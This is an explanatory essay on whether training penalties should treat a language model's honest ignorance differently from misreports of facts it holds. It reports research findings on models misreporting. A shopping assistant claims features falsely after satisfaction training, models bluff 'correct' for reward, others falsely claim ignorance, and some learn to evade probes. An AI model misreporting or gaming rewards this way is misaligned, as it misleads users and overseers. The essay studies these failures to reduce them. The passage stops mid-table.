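# Should training penalties depend on whether the model knew the truth?

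## Two kinds of false answer and how training corrects them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. It gets most of its facts from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge quantity of existing text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions, largely by rewarding some answers and penalising others. It makes sense to penalise false answers, but it is less clear whether they all deserve the same penalty, because a model can get a question wrong for more than one reason.

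The Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, which ocean the trench belongs to. The model answered "Indian Ocean" when the question followed three sample questions with correct answers, but "Pacific Ocean" when it followed an instruction to be factual and precise. Suppose a second model answers "Pacific Ocean" however the question is phrased, and never gives the right ocean in any number of attempts. The two wrong answers look the same on a test. Should training correct them in the same way?

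The second model's answer is an *ignorance error*, a false statement from a model that has no usable access to the truth. Mistral's is a *misreport*, a false statement from a model that has the truth available. "Misreport" implies no motive, so it covers both Mistral's apparently motiveless slip about the trench and a shopping assistant's false claim about a product whose specifications it has been given. A *uniform penalty* is the same for every wrong answer. A *knowledge-dependent penalty* uses an estimate of what the model knew to adjust the penalty for a wrong answer or the reward for saying "I don't know".

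Some evidence suggests that the two errors need different treatment. Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times. They counted the model as lacking the fact if it never gave the right answer, and as having the fact if it gave the right answer every time. They then looked for altered prompts that made the model answer wrongly even when it had the fact, which happened on 4% to 24% of such questions. Next they added a line telling the model to be entirely factual regardless of any problems in the surrounding text. Depending on the model and the prompt, this corrected 9% to 51% of the wrong answers where the model had the fact, but at most about 3% of those where it lacked the fact, since an instruction cannot supply missing knowledge. The experiment tested an instruction rather than a penalty, so it leaves open whether penalties should differ too.

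### Cases in between

Simhi and colleagues treat knowledge as a spectrum and set aside the questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Someone designing a reward cannot exclude those questions, because every answer in training has to receive a reward.

Many of the cases between these two kinds involve facts that a model recalls under some prompts but not others. A model may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it within the passage where it probably appeared in pretraining. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store nearly all the facts in the paper's benchmark, but they often cannot recall them when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes more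 extreme cases, in which a model ranks the right answer above every wrong one but does not produce it in a thousand attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such facts by giving the model the first fragment of the right answer and having it complete the rest.

The thousand-attempt cases are close to ignorance. The fact is somewhere in the model's parameters, but it is of little use when the model cannot reach it from the question asked. If an ordinary rewording of the question brings the fact out, the error is better called a misreport. Where to draw the line between ignorance and misreport is a choice, and it determines which answers a knowledge-dependent penalty penalizes more heavily.

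Indifference to truth is harder to place. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true; a liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a measurement. They asked a model multiple-choice questions to find the probability $p$ it gave to a statement, recorded whether it then claimed the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$), and computed

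$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. If $r$ is near 1, claims follow beliefs. If it is near −1, the model systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes, which is lying. Near 0, the claims have come loose from the beliefs and the index approaches 1.

Liang and colleagues also compared a shopping assistant, built on Meta's Llama-3-8b, before and after training for user satisfaction. When the product data said that an item lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming that the item had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the data did not mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. Claims that contradict the data are misreports, while claims made without data are ignorance errors if they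 turn out to be false. The same acquired habit produced both, so a penalty on misreports alone would address only part of it.

A sincere false belief is easier to correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of a football referee who reports the linesmen's offside call when the linesmen are mistaken. The referee is honest but wrong. A model makes the same kind of mistake, an ignorance error, when it repeats with full confidence a popular misconception it learned in pretraining.

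### Honesty and accuracy

The referee example shows why honesty and accuracy need separate definitions. *Honesty* is saying what one believes, and *accuracy* is saying what is true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model several times, in neutral terms, about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and count a consistent reply as its belief. Then they give the model a reason to say something else, such as a request for a persuasive text that the real figure would undermine. They measure honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60), so more knowledge does not eliminate misreports.

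Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, and point out that such a statement may happen to be true. If the trench is in the Indian Ocean, a model that believes it is in the Pacific but answers "Indian" is dishonest, yet it receives the full reward for a correct answer.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that current AI systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the more moderate claim that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a system assesses to be true. Most experimenters respond by using a test to decide what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes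 something if the text in front of it clearly establishes the point, if it says so once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if it could not have done well in training without absorbing it. The wording of an answer is often not enough to show whether it is false, since two models may deny having the same hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. The objection to the word "lie" is fair, but it has much less force against "misreport", which requires that the truth be available to the model but not that the model deliberately depart from it.

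### What training does to an answer

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *reward* is a number that scores the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, where the policy determines whether the heater switches on, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers.

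*Supervised fine-tuning* is training by imitation. Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive word of those answers more probable. This mainly teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Developers don't grade the model's own answers at this stage, so there is no penalty in the strict sense. To treat the two kinds of error differently, a designer has to supply examples that give the right answer where the model knows the fact and "I don't know" where it doesn't.

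*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) grades answers that the model writes itself. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes each of the reward model's training examples as an instruction with one chosen and one rejected response. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores while keeping it fairly close to its starting point. The score measures what people preferred. The shopping assistant fits DeVilling's argument in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that raters mark down hesitation and admitted ignorance, so a policy trained this way drifts towards confident assertion whether or not it has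 grounds for what it says.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or with checkable answers, replaces the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a reference and gives, say, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. This works for mathematics, code and short factual questions, and much less well for essays. The score depends only on the answer and the reference, so a charming answer gets no extra reward. But the score also doesn't reflect what the model would have said under another prompt, so in its plain form the method applies a uniform penalty.

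The missing information might come from a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates some property of the model's internal state from its activations (the numbers the network computes before producing each word). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number from one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers run the model on statements already labeled, for example as honest or deceptive, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups. A probe doesn't change the model itself, and it affects training only if someone uses its output to adjust the reward.

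In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how a penalty affects each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces in one step. The penalty lowers the score of the token the model produced and raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to the probability it already had. Suppose the right answer is "Indian", and a model gives "Pacific" 60%, "Indian" 30% and everything else 10%. After a penalty on "Pacific", three quarters of the upward push goes to "Indian". If the model gives "Indian" only 1%, a fortieth of the push goes there, and most of the rest goes to other wrong oceans, or to "I don't know" if that had any appreciable probability. So even a uniform penalty acts differently on the two kinds of error. When Zhu and colleagues trained a mathematics model only by penalizing its wrong answers,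 its first-attempt accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, as one would expect if the right answers were often the next most probable.

The Java Trench answer matters little to developers in itself, but the parameters that produced it also produce many other answers, so penalising it makes similar behaviour less likely too. The practical question is which behaviour turns out to be similar. A penalised misreport might teach the policy to name the Indian Ocean, to say what it has grounds for, to decline whenever a question looks hard, or to misreport only where no check will catch it. Any of these would avoid the penalty on the training question. Some effects clearly do carry over to other questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on one set of factual questions and found fewer false answers on three other sets, and also on school mathematics, where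 12.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 16.3% without the training. Its tests count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions (answers such as "I don't know"), but they don't compare what a model says with what it believes, so they can't show whether the models became more honest or better at judging when to be cautious.

### Three ways to set the penalty

The simplest policy is to penalize all errors equally. Wei and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This did slightly better overall than a version that also used an estimate of what the model knew. They attribute the difference to the estimate, which they made before training and which became outdated as the model changed. But the result is evidence against only one such design, which rewarded the model for abstaining when it lacked the fact and never increased the penalty for a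 misreport. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a related standard for governance, against "negligent falsehoods", statements unacceptably likely to be false, rather than against statements known to be false. This standard would excuse a well-grounded claim that turns out to be wrong, so it is not quite a uniform penalty, but the judge would not have to determine what the model believed.

One argument for penalizing misreports more heavily than ignorance errors is that the model already knows the truth, so a penalty can push it towards the correct answer. Correcting an ignorance error requires an outside source or an abstention. Greater knowledge also will not remove misreports, if the correlations in the MASK results hold up. But someone has to estimate what the model knew. If that estimate is mistaken, training can punish honest ignorance as if it were deceit, and if a detector produces the estimate,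 the model may learn to evade the detector.

Developers can also leave the penalty alone and reward admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method that trains a model to report, after its answer, where it broke instructions or took shortcuts. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not change the reward for the answer, even if it reveals that the model cheated. Developers therefore do not need to decide in advance which errors were culpable. But this method also treats the two kinds of error unevenly. Honest confession fails more often when the original fault came from genuine confusion, presumably because a model can hardly report a mistake it cannot recognise. The confession also comes after the false answer, so it may expose the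 error but does not prevent it.

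## What training teaches when every error costs the same

A training rule can penalize every wrong answer equally and still change the model more on some questions than on others. How much it changes the model depends on how likely the model already was to give the right answer, which depends largely on what the model knows.

The arithmetic is simplest in supervised fine-tuning, which lowers a quantity called the *loss*. If the model gives a reference answer probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, or 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$. The adjustment grows more slowly than the loss. For a single token, training raises the right token's score by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.10 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Fine-tuning therefore raises the score about ten times as much for a fact the model barely knows as for one it knows well.

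### Imitating answers the model does not know

Suppose the training data give "Indian Ocean" as the answer to the question about the Java Trench, and the model gave that answer a probability of 1%. The model can lower its loss by learning the fact. It can also do so by learning a more general pattern of answering questions about oceans by confidently naming an ocean, whether or not it has grounds for the answer.

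John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this second lesson is a cause of hallucination. The people who write the sample answers know things the model does not. The model copies their confidence without their knowledge, so it learns to guess. By the same reasoning, a sample answer of "I don't know" teaches a model that knows the answer to withhold it. What an example teaches therefore depends on what the model already knows. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported a result that seemed to fit. Models that learned unknown facts in fine-tuning began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

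Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They asked a small Qwen model each question 20 times, with varying sample questions before it, kept the facts the model always or never got right, and trained it on 8,000 of each kind. Accuracy on known facts held back for testing rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

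That much is compatible with Schulman's account, but the next experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names stitched together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Training on a million name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, the model should have learned that habit just as well from the codes. Interference is a better explanation. The model stores Bergadena close to Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece disturbs its knowledge that Milan is in Italy.

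Interference does not fully rule out the guessing account, because this test used only facts the model had known. A model that had also learned to bluff about everything else would have scored the same. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning led models to make up plausible answers to questions beyond their knowledge instead of expressing uncertainty. Yet probes could still separate the questions a model could answer from those it could not, and even probes fitted before the fine-tuning worked afterwards. The models had kept a usable signal of their own ignorance but stopped acting on it. So fine-tuning on unknown facts probably both overwrites neighbouring facts, which produces new ignorance errors, and weakens the habit of admitting ignorance.

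Both kinds of harm depend on what the model knew beforehand, and developers can reduce at least the first without changing the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to 2 by also training the model to stay close to its own earlier answers. When they updated only the network's attention layers, which move information between words, the model learned the question format, picked up just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the held-back facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that errors depended less on the overall share of new facts than on whether any one type of knowledge consisted entirely of them. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training reversed much of the damage.

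### Imitating answers the model disbelieves

The loss is even higher when the reference answer is false and the model knows the truth. If the model assigns the false answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9, and training strongly pushes the model to replace its correct answer with one it knows is false.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied what else changes when this happens. They collected wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and had a model rewrite them several times to make them more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. None of this material was harmful. They then asked the trained models unrelated open-ended questions and counted the *misaligned* answers, those that were harmful or otherwise at odds with what developers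 want. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones, with little loss of general ability. In multiple-choice form, the models still preferred the true answers to the ones they had learned to give.

A model may disbelieve a very wrong answer more strongly than a slightly wrong one, but an absurd solution to a sum may also look like the work of someone careless or malicious. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore took 12 facts from recent news and taught the model a false version of each in two ways. One set of training texts was written under instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, but the training data left out the instructions. The other set described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. Training on the coherent world produced less misalignment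 for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained to assert the falsehoods, misalignment was higher when a probe still rated the true version further above the false one (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another).

The test used only twelve facts, and the two sets of texts differed in wording as well as believability. Still, the result favours conflict with the model's beliefs, rather than falsehood itself, as the explanation. Earlier experiments point the same way. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a Llama model scored 34.5 on a measure of deception after training on severely incorrect medical data, and 22.2 after training on standard medical data. The twelve-fact result also matters in practice because ordinary screening missed the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it caught most of the openly harmful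 medical and financial advice used for comparison.

Under a uniform rule, the effect of an error in the answer key therefore depends on whether the model knows the fact. A wrong reference answer teaches a false belief to a model that does not know the fact, but it teaches a model that does know to say something it does not believe, and this behavior can spread to other subjects. A reward that marks true answers as wrong may also teach this behavior, though these experiments used only imitation.

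### Reward relative to the group

Reinforcement learning introduces another inequality. A common algorithm for training with checkable answers is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better or worse an answer is than the model's usual answer to that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

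Suppose eight answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. If six are right, the average is 0.75, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.75.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum over the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
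| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −2.0 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A wrong answer gets the same score in every row, but its effective penalty is the share of the group that got the question right. An isolated slip on a question the model usually answers correctly is penalized three times as heavily as a wrong answer on a question it usually fails. In this sense, relative reward already penalizes errors more when the model could have avoided them, which looks a little like blame. But slips are rare where the model usually succeeds, so the total pressure against wrong answers, shown in the last column, is greatest where the model is right half the time.

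The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which increases the penalty for rare errors. A wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 when six of the eight answers are right and −2.65 when seven are.

A uniform reward thus contains a rough estimate of what the model can do, updated at every training step. That may be one reason why *TruthRL* gained nothing from adding a knowledge estimate made before training. But this estimate covers only the model's answers to one wording of the question. If Mistral answers "Pacific" all eight times to the prompt that misled it about the Java Trench, every advantage is zero and training does not correct the error, even though it is a misreport and Mistral would answer correctly if the question were reworded.

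When no answer in the group is right, the model can learn only if the answers receive different scores, which abstention makes possible. Suppose a right answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A group of seven wrong answers and one abstention averages −0.875, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.875 and training encourages it. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −0.625, so the same scoring discourages it.

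Training can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains in its samples. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Granite model on mathematics problems, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training and on none afterwards. Its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but every remaining failure was a confident wrong answer.

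### The price at which abstaining pays

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn

$$p - (1-p)L$$

by answering. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 1$, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, and with $L = 9$, above 90%. For a given probability $p$ of being correct, the break-even penalty is $p/(1-p)$, which is 2.33 at $p = 0.7$. With $L = 0$, there is no threshold and any guess is worth making.

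In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models set $L = 0$, and that training models to do well on these tests teaches them to guess. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers as either right or wrong, and none of those nine gave credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula).

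They also explain why models have so much to guess about. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. These are ignorance errors. A penalty can make "I don't know" a better answer than a guess, but it can't supply the missing dates.

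Probably the best argument for leaving the penalty uniform is that nobody besides the model has to find out which facts it knows. The developer sets one penalty, and a model that can judge its chance $p$ of being right then answers when it knows the fact and abstains when it doesn't. This works only if the model can estimate $p$ fairly well and acts on that estimate.

Telling models the penalty for a mistake did little to make them abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a mistake, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. With a 100-point penalty, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly averages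 −9.1 points a question, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

Training with the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the reward above. They trained a small Qwen model on puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth, once for each of six penalties. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

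On harder school mathematics, the tradeoff between errors and abstentions was less favorable. A larger Qwen model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. A penalty of 1 lowered the error rate to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems, about one percentage point fewer than before. A penalty of 10 lowered the error rate to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Since it had solved close to 89% without a penalty, many of those abstentions must have been false claims of ignorance.

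The threshold formula also helps explain what Jha and colleagues found when they varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for an abstention, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > (1+r)/2$. Their Granite model was right on about 47% of the questions. It abstained on 0% of them when $r$ put the threshold at 25%, 7% at 37.5%, 78% at 50% and 100% at 65%. A stronger Qwen model, right about two-thirds of the time, abstained on 41% at the 65% threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are imprecise, but Granite's abstention rate jumped when the threshold passed its *average* accuracy. If it had judged each question separately, the rate would have risen more gradually.

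Each fixed penalty also commits a model to a single threshold, a drawback that motivates *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). One way out is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it as if it faced every threshold at once. Suppose the model states confidence $c$ and counts as answering whenever $c$ is above the threshold $t$. Scale the points so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, which keeps the ratio $t/(1-t)$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and doubling the result for tidiness, gives

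$$2c - c^2 \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -c^2 \ \text{ for a wrong one}.$$

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2cq - c^2$, which is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $q$. With a true chance of 0.7, a model earns 0.49 on average by saying 0.7 and 0.40 by claiming certainty. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1, even though the reward isn't based on what the model knew. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared their fixed penalties with a model trained on a similar confidence reward, the fixed penalties did better wherever errors were penalized.

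### When the safe answer is a false one

In these schemes the safe option is "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that make a false claim the safe option in *Honesty Is a Race*. They give a model a Python function and ask whether the function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function on it. It can also answer "correct", which tests cannot fully confirm because they can miss bugs. The reward is $b$ for answering "correct", given without checking, $r$ for a working counterexample and zero for a failed one.

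On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Honesty should therefore survive training when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

This condition is the same as the abstention threshold once $L$ is added to every reward in the abstention scheme, which makes the sure reward $b = L$ and the reward for success $r = 1 + L$. The bluff earns $b$ whether the model failed to find the bug or could easily have found it, so ignorance errors and misreports receive the same reward.

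Most of the experiments used a logic task that stands in for the code. The model gets some facts and if-then rules and answers whether a goal follows from them. Answering "it follows" without a proof earns $b$. Answering "it does not follow" earns $r$ if the model also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list. Honesty is measured as the share of goals that don't follow for which the model answers "it does not follow". The main model, a three-billion-parameter Qwen, was nearly always honest at the start, and 77% of its lists were valid.

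Bottman and Oblomkov compared this checked reward with a *lottery*, which rewarded the honest verdict at random, 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checked reward increased as the lists improved. At $pr/b = 0.95$, where bluffing has a slight edge, all four checked runs fell well below their starting level of honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With $r = 0.737$, an honest attempt earned 0.57 on average at first, slightly less than the bluff's $b = 0.6$. By the end, the checked models were producing valid lists 86–87% of the time, so an honest attempt earned about 0.64 and bluffing had become the worse choice. In the race that the title refers to, honest attempts have to improve before bluffs crowd them out. At a ratio of 0.80, bluffs crowded them out in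 the checked runs too.

The simple rule held up well across seven conditions: four versions of the logic task, two code models and abstention on school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. In six conditions, the checked runs collapsed at one ratio and survived at a higher one. The range between those two ratios included 1 in four conditions and lay just below 1 in the other two. Some of these ranges are wide, though, and many of their endpoints rest on a single run. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters.

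The rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training on them makes the model readier to say "correct" everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when

$$\tilde p\, r > b + \frac{W_o}{W_t}\, s\, c.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate on the buggy functions the model is still undecided about. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how much indecision remains on the buggy functions and on the correct ones, $c$ is the penalty for calling a correct function buggy, and $s$ measures how far training on correct functions shifts the verdict on buggy ones. On code, the added term started out nearly as large as $b$, so the initial bar was about twice as high as the simple rule implies. One code model, trained at a ratio of 1.25, went from reporting 66% of the bugs to reporting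 none, and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. The model can recover because the added term shrinks as its verdicts on correct functions settle.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes the opposite problem. From the same measurements, the researchers predicted that above a ratio of about 2.2 the code models would start to call correct functions buggy. At a ratio of 2, both models recognised correct functions about as often as before training, 79% and 78% of the time. At a ratio of 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time. When one model trained on buggy functions alone, it reported every bug within 20 steps, and by step 30 it called no correct function correct. A designer who penalises misreports very heavily runs the same risk, because the model may learn to make the accusation or disclaimer habitually, even where it is false.

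A model that has already improved can withstand a harsher ratio. On the harder version of the logic task, models that were first rewarded only for valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest at a harsh ratio. When the same model trained at that ratio from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%.

### False claims of ignorance

The school mathematics runs used the ordinary abstention reward on a small Qwen model that was right 70.1% of the time, which makes the break-even penalty 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of the test problems. With four times that penalty, it abstained on 99% or more, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. On those problems, "I don't know" was false. Training had replaced wrong answers with false claims about the model's own ability, which the reward favored.

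At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose above the 75% that this penalty requires. It was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. But its success rate on a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would answer. Under low penalties it still answered most of the problems on which abstaining would have scored higher, and under the high penalty it stopped answering problems it could reliably solve.

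This weakens the argument that a uniform penalty lets a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. The puzzle experiments are more encouraging, since those models did separate easy puzzles from hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov stopped their mathematics runs at 100 steps, so those models might have recovered with more training. Recovery was unlikely in both high-penalty runs, however, because the models had stopped giving answers by step 80 and the algorithm cannot reinforce an answer that the model no longer gives. One proposed remedy is to make rewards depend on whether the model could have answered.

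### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that always gives the verdict with the highest expected reward might have lost the ability to tell the cases apart. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic task. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the model's activations to predict whether the goal follows. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to ten models that had collapsed into answering "it follows" almost every time.

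Given one goal that follows and one that does not, the probe still scored the first higher between 92% and 99% of the time (this measure is called the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). The models therefore kept information that distinguished the true verdict from the false one, so their false answers were misreports in the sense used here.

In the models that gave false answers, the probe's original cutoff classed between 55% and 98% of the goals that do not follow as following, in agreement with those answers. Training had moved most of the scores for these goals past the cutoff, though they still tended to rank below the scores for goals that do follow. In the runs that stayed or became honest again, the old cutoff remained 91% to 99.6% accurate. Someone who used such a probe to set penalties without readjusting its cutoff would have taken most of the misreports for sincere mistakes, and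 would have done so most often in the models that most needed correcting.

### Rewarding approval

Unlike a reward with one unverified verdict, a reward for user satisfaction does not depend at all on whether a claim is true. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained this way came to claim features far more often, both where the product data ruled them out and where the data did not mention them. Which increase is larger depends on the measure. The rate of claims that contradicted the data rose almost sixfold, or 56 percentage points, while the rate of claims without data rose fourfold, or 64 points. Liang and colleagues compared odds, the number of such claims for each reply that made none. The odds rose about 16-fold where the data ruled the feature out and 21-fold where the data did not mention it, and they conclude that the training amplified deception more where the truth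 was unknown.

The largest drop was in how often the assistant admitted ignorance. When the data did not mention the feature, it said that it could not tell in 62.3% of cases before the training and in 9.7% afterwards. When the data ruled the feature out, honest denials fell from 61.9% to 25.8%. The assistant improved only when the item really had the feature, saying so 97.8% of the time, up from 87.5%.

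That gain is of little use to a customer. The experiment used equal numbers of the three kinds of case, so the figures show how often the product data supported the assistant's claims that an item had the wanted feature. That share fell from about 73% before the training to about 39% afterwards.

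## Should fault matter? Arguments from law, psychology and teaching

When a shopping assistant wrongly says that a product has a feature, a customer who pays for that feature loses the same money whether or not the assistant had the specifications, but the assistant's fault differs. Courts have long had to decide how much fault should count when people make false statements, and psychologists have measured how much it counts when people punish each other. Some of their reasons also apply to training a language model, while others depend on facts about people that aren't true of a model.

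### An honest mistake in a prospectus

In February 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth told investors that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. The Act did allow steam, but only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent except for certain parts of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued five directors for deceit.

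The directors testified that they had assumed the Board would consent, and the trial judge believed them. The Court of Appeal still held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for their belief. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell ruled that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or recklessly makes it without caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if the speaker was careless in forming it. A person who knowingly says something false commits fraud whatever their motive, even if they did not mean to cheat anyone.

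Fraud is the most demanding of three standards that a court might apply to a false statement. Each has a rough counterpart in training.

| Standard | What the speaker must have done wrong | Closest training rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Made a false statement without honestly believing it | Penalty on misreports alone |
| Negligence | Taken too little care over whether the statement was true | Penalty on errors the model could have recognised as likely |
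| Strict liability | Nothing beyond making the false statement | Uniform penalty |

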